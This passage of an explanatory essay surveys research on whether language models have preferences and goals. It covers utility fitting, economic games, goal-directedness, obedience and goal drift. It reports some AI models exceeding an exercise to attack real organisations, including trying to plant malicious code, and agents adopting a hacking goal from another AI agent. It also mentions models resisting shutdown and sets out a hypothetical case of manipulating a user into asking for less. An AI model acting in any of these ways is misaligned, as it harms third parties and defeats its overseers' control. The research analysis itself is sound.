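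Mazeika and colleagues tested the fit by predicting answers they had left out when calculating the utilities. The predictions for GPT-4o were right 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. These utility functions predict choices that weren't used to calculate them, unlike the function anyone can invent for a twitching robot, but so far they predict only more answers of the same kind.

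Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value a lottery at its expected utility, as expected utility theory requires. They inferred the sizes of the utilities from how reliably a model chose between outcomes that were sure to happen, so the model might value lotteries differently. If $100 has a utility of 1 and getting nothing has a utility of −1, a fair coin toss between them should have a utility of 0. If the model's answers place the coin toss at 0.4, the error is 0.4. The average error was smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.87 between the error and a model's score on a test of general knowledge. A model could pass this test by doing arithmetic with the stated probabilities, but the error was also smaller in more capable models for uncertain events such as an upcoming election, where the model had to supply the probabilities itself.

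Mazeika and colleagues also looked inside the models, training linear formulas to predict the utilities from a model's internal activity. The formulas did little better than chance on a model with one billion parameters, but on one with 70 billion they were almost as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the model's answers. Large models therefore contain information about how they will rank an outcome. The mechanistic version of the account also requires this information to guide what the model does, and the formulas can't show whether it does.

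To test something closer to ordinary behaviour, the researchers asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, and checked whether they chose the option with the highest utility. Larger models chose it more often, while Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, chose it only 36.6% of the time. Even the stated values varied with how the models were asked. When asked directly, models denied valuing one group's lives above another's, but their choices between pairs of options implied that they would trade lives in some countries for lives in others at unequal rates.

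### The same payoffs in different words

Economists use games to find out what people value, because a player's choice determines what each person gets. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) tried this on ten open-weight models. In its version of the dictator game, player A offers player B a share of a sum of money. If B rejects the offer, A keeps everything, so a selfish A should offer nothing. Most of the models offered close to half, whether the sum was large or small. The main exception was Google's Gemma 3, which offered nothing.

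Cook and colleagues fitted these offers with a utility function that subtracts a penalty for inequality:

v(p) = (1 − p) − α × max(1 − 2p, 0) − β × max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is what A keeps. The number α measures A's dislike of getting more than B, and β measures A's dislike of getting less. For Mistral v0.3, a small model, α is estimated at about 1.8. Keeping everything is then worth 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 and an equal split is worth 0.5, so the model should split equally. Cook and colleagues compare this with an estimate of about 0.42 from experiments on people. With that value, keeping everything is worth 0.58, which is more than the equal split.

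The models look unusually fair on this evidence, but the result depends heavily on the wording. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended offering about 1% of the money when it advised player A, but offered about 44% when it was prompted to be player A in the same story. Several models that had split the money evenly moved towards selfish choices when Cook and colleagues presented the problem as a currency trade with the same mathematical structure. A utility function that depends only on who gets how much can't explain these changes, because the payoffs were the same.

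To test whether the models were playing different characters, each with its own preferences, Cook and colleagues gave them 60 invented personal profiles, with details such as age, occupation and city. The profiles explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but less than 6% in the other models'. Most models kept splitting the money and changed only their justification to suit the character. One playing an accountant, for example, appealed to her professional experience. Their fairness in this game therefore doesn't seem to belong to one particular character, though it does depend on recognising that the situation calls for fairness.

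The researchers could also change the offers by altering the model's internal activity. They recorded how this activity differed between prompts that called the model a "rationally optimizing agent" and prompts that called it "fair and equitable". Adding this difference to the activity during the game pushed offers towards zero, and subtracting it pushed them towards half. This is stronger evidence than a formula that only predicts utilities, because it shows that something inside the model affects its choices. But the change in activity might affect the model's style of response rather than how it values outcomes.

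The models were less consistent in a job-search task. In one version, an unemployed worker gets a daily benefit and a new job offer each day. Accepting an offer means earning that wage for life. Suppose the benefit is $100, today's offer is $150, and the worker knows that tomorrow's will be $200. Accepting today is better if

150 ≥ 100 × (1 − β) + 200 × β

where β is now the worker's discount factor, the value today of a dollar that arrives tomorrow. A worker who accepts must have a β of 0.5 or less. Cook and colleagues worked backwards in a similar way from the lowest wage each model would accept.

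Gemma 3 nearly always had a clear lowest wage it would accept, while Mistral v0.3 accepted almost anything. Where the researchers could calculate a discount factor, the averages mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.5 a day, a dollar that arrives in a week is worth less than a cent today. The job-search prompt told the models to maximise lifetime income, so they had no reason to discount later money beyond the small chance of dying first. Estimates for the same model and prompt also varied widely, with standard deviations of about 0.2 to 0.3. The estimates describe the models' choices but probably don't measure a stable degree of patience.

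*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) also finds that context matters. Every model chose premium products more often when the prompt suggested pleasure rather than practicality, and on average they were more than twice as likely to do so. Describing a purchase as a special treat increased premium choices by 248%, and paying with a gift card instead of a bank account increased them by 36%. People show similar effects, so sensitivity to context doesn't prove that models lack preferences. A treat may be a good reason to want something different, but it is harder to see why the source of the money should matter.

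*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) directly compares models' stated preferences with how they play games. It estimates a model's preferences from its answers to questions, then uses them to predict its choices in the final round of various games, when there are no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would get for itself. The size of the errors about the partner's payoff or the environment varied by game and model.

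### Whether models work harder for what they prefer

People show what they want partly by how hard they work for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, also work harder for what they prefer. They first repeated the paired choices, this time about policies and about saving people of different nationalities or religions, or different animals. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the answers left out of the fitting, so the earlier finding of coherent preferences replicated well.

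Next, they had each model write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models, which were not told the promised outcome, then judged which piece was better.

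An agent that valued these outcomes would sometimes have a reason to try harder. Suppose extra care raises the chance of winning from 30% to 40%, and the model values avoiding the extra effort at 0.5. Extra care is worthwhile if the outcome is worth 10, because it adds 0.1 × 10 = 1 to expected value, but not if the outcome is worth 1, because it then adds only 0.1.

Zhou and Ackerman compared this incentive with three other changes to the prompt. A score of 50% means that the change made no difference.

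| Change to the prompt | How often the judges preferred the resulting work |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| Added plea to make the greatest possible effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes did not reliably change the quality of the work for any of the seven models on any of the four tasks. A larger gap between the two utilities didn't help, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a prompt with no promised outcome. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference. The plea for effort did improve the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models had not already been doing their best, and the judges could recognise better work.

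The models did worse work when the outcome was harmful, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. Harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of prompt as the sponsor, which suggests that the models didn't ignore the sponsor just because the competition was obviously invented. This is the closest the experiment comes to showing a model acting on the value of an outcome, but it could also be a side effect of training models to refuse harmful requests, which would not require the model to predict or value anything.

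Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between pairs are not evidence of desires that motivate behaviour, and that undesirable preferences found this way are not necessarily a safety concern. The experiment supports the first conclusion well for these models and tasks, although it didn't include the most advanced models. The second conclusion needs more caution, because they mention a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their pattern of refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A model that ranks some nationalities' lives above others could therefore give biased advice without working harder for the people it ranks highest.

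### How fully models pursue a task

If stated preferences say little about effort, the task itself may be a better candidate for the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses its abilities towards the goal in its prompt. Their measure is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

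where each result is an average. A score of 1 means that the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. A weak model can therefore score 1 on a task it does badly.

In one task, Everitt and colleagues asked a model to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement has a typical error of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, one measurement is typically off by 0.8 cm, but the average of 16 measurements is usually within about 0.2 cm. To test how well the model could measure, they first asked it only to estimate a single block's height. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured equally well during the larger task. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. If the simulated towers average 16.8 cm and the model's actual towers average 16.2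 cm, the model has achieved 1.2 cm of a possible 1.8 cm improvement over random choice, which gives a score of 0.67.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of the task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure several times, and continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its work worse. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that a model's goal-directedness is fairly stable across tasks. The models are now old, so their ranking matters less than the method.

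A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has no goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that they measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt, and developers may also have trained these models to keep their answers short. If each extra measurement counts against the aim of being brief, stopping early could be the best way to balance the two aims. People make similar trade-offs between doing a task and saving energy.

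*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines what else might attract a model. The researchers told GPT-OSS-20B, a model OpenAI released in 2025, to reach a square in a maze. Rotating or reflecting the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to how well it did. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key 67.3% of the time.

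This resembles the game program that collected more keys than it could use. That program was trained on levels where every key was useful, whereas this model was following written instructions, and its tendency to pursue keys probably came from its earlier training. Its main goal was still the square, which it almost always reached in the maze with the door removed.

The researchers also trained classifiers on the model's internal activity and used them to recover a rough map of the maze, including the positions of the model and the goal, and several steps of a plan. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Before the model reasoned in writing, its activity contained more information about the layout and later steps, and afterwards it contained more about the next move. This is some of the best evidence that a language model meets part of the mechanistic version, since the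 model represents its situation and its coming actions. The evidence doesn't show that the model assigns a value to reaching the square.

### Task, obedience or neither

An instructed goal fits easily into the formula for expected value. We only have to let utility depend on the instruction i as well as on the outcome o:

EV(a) = Σ P(o given a) × U(o, i)

If the instruction is to build the tallest tower, U is the tower's height. If it is to build two equal towers, U can be the height of the shorter one. The same system then pursues different outcomes under different instructions, although U, which takes the instruction as an input, never changes.

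This leaves open what the system seeks for its own sake. The instruction might make the task a new final goal, so that the system would still value a tall tower even if the user changed their mind. Or the system might value doing whatever the current instruction says, and build the tower only as a means to that. It would behave the same way in either case until the instruction changed, as with the robot whose sleeping owner woke and asked it to switch off her capsule.

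Obedience is trickier to define than it looks. Suppose a model values success at whatever the current instruction is, and it has a 60% chance of repairing a faulty program. It could try to persuade the user to ask only for a description of the fault, which it would get right 99% of the time. If persuasion works 80% of the time and does no harm otherwise, the expected value of trying is

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.912

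This is more than 0.6, so the model should talk the user into asking for less, which few people would call obedient. To avoid this, U would have to be based on the instruction the user would have given without the model's influence, and the model would have to estimate that instruction.

Alternatively, the model may have no final goal of either kind. The instruction could trigger behaviour that training has attached to such instructions, or the model could be continuing the text as a certain sort of character would.

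In Zhou and Ackerman's writing tasks, pleading with the model to try harder improved its work. If the model's final goal were a good essay, it should write its best essay without the plea. The improvement fits obedience better, because the plea changes what the model has to do to follow the instructions. But calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also improved the work, even though it asks for nothing new. This fits the idea that the model writes as the character in the prompt would. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting shutdown once the prompt gave shutdown priority, which also fits obedience better than attachment to the task.

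Even then, obedience is only approximate. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave models a goal at the start and then exposed them to pressures towards competing goals. The best system, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns as the text got longer. A system that had adopted a new final goal would have no reason to drift this way, and neither would one that valued obedience, as long as the original instruction still applied. The tendency to repeat patterns looks more like an effect of text prediction.

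Butlin accepts that many language agents are agents but doubts that their goals amount to desires. The philosopher Warren Quinn gives the example of a man in a state that makes him turn on every radio he can, though he sees nothing good in doing so. For Butlin, a desire must play a part in real practical reasoning, and the agent must acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together. The Smallville characters fail this second condition because their designers fixed their goals, and when the characters reflect, they revise only their memories. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that language agents, unlike a man with an isolated compulsion, work out how their goals serve broader objectives.

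The expected value account requires less than Butlin does. The man with the radios can predict which movement will turn one on and choose it for that reason, so turning on radios is a goal of his in the mechanistic sense, even if he has no desire for it in Butlin's sense. A language model could likewise have the goal of building its tower without desiring it in Butlin's sense.

### Two incidents in 2026

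In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to Levine, the goal came from another AI agent, not a human. Investigators reconstructed what happened from the agents' written reasoning about the attack.

In the formula above, i can be any text that a system treats as an instruction, whoever or whatever wrote it. The agents had an assigned task, but we can't explain their conduct by finding the person who wanted the site hacked. We learn much less from the incident about what the agents valued, because hundreds of agents could have behaved this way whether they wanted to hack the site or merely did as they were told.

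The other incident happened the same month, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project, though no real-world harm resulted.

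The institute then recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model frequently attacked even when, if asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. While acting, it often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its reasons were invalid. Other companies' models produced similar results.

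An observer could explain the attacks in terms of expected value. Suppose that the model assigns a value of 1 to getting the data and −10 to harming real people, and that an attack raises the chance of getting the data from 20% to 70%. The attack then adds 0.5 to expected value through the data and subtracts 10 times the probability that the people are real. If that probability is 2%, the reduction is 0.2 and the model attacks. If it is 90%, the reduction is 9 and the model does not attack. The model's conduct fits the low probability, even though its answers fit the high one. But the conduct would fit a high probability equally well if harm counted for very little while the model was working on the task. As with the mouse that might be a mistaken cheese-avoider, we can't tell from the model's actions alone whether its beliefs or its values were at fault.

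On either explanation, asking the model about harm did not reveal what it would do. The writing experiment gave no reason to expect this, because its models did worse work when that work would have served a harmful cause. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even when a model's reasoning describes its targets as simulated.
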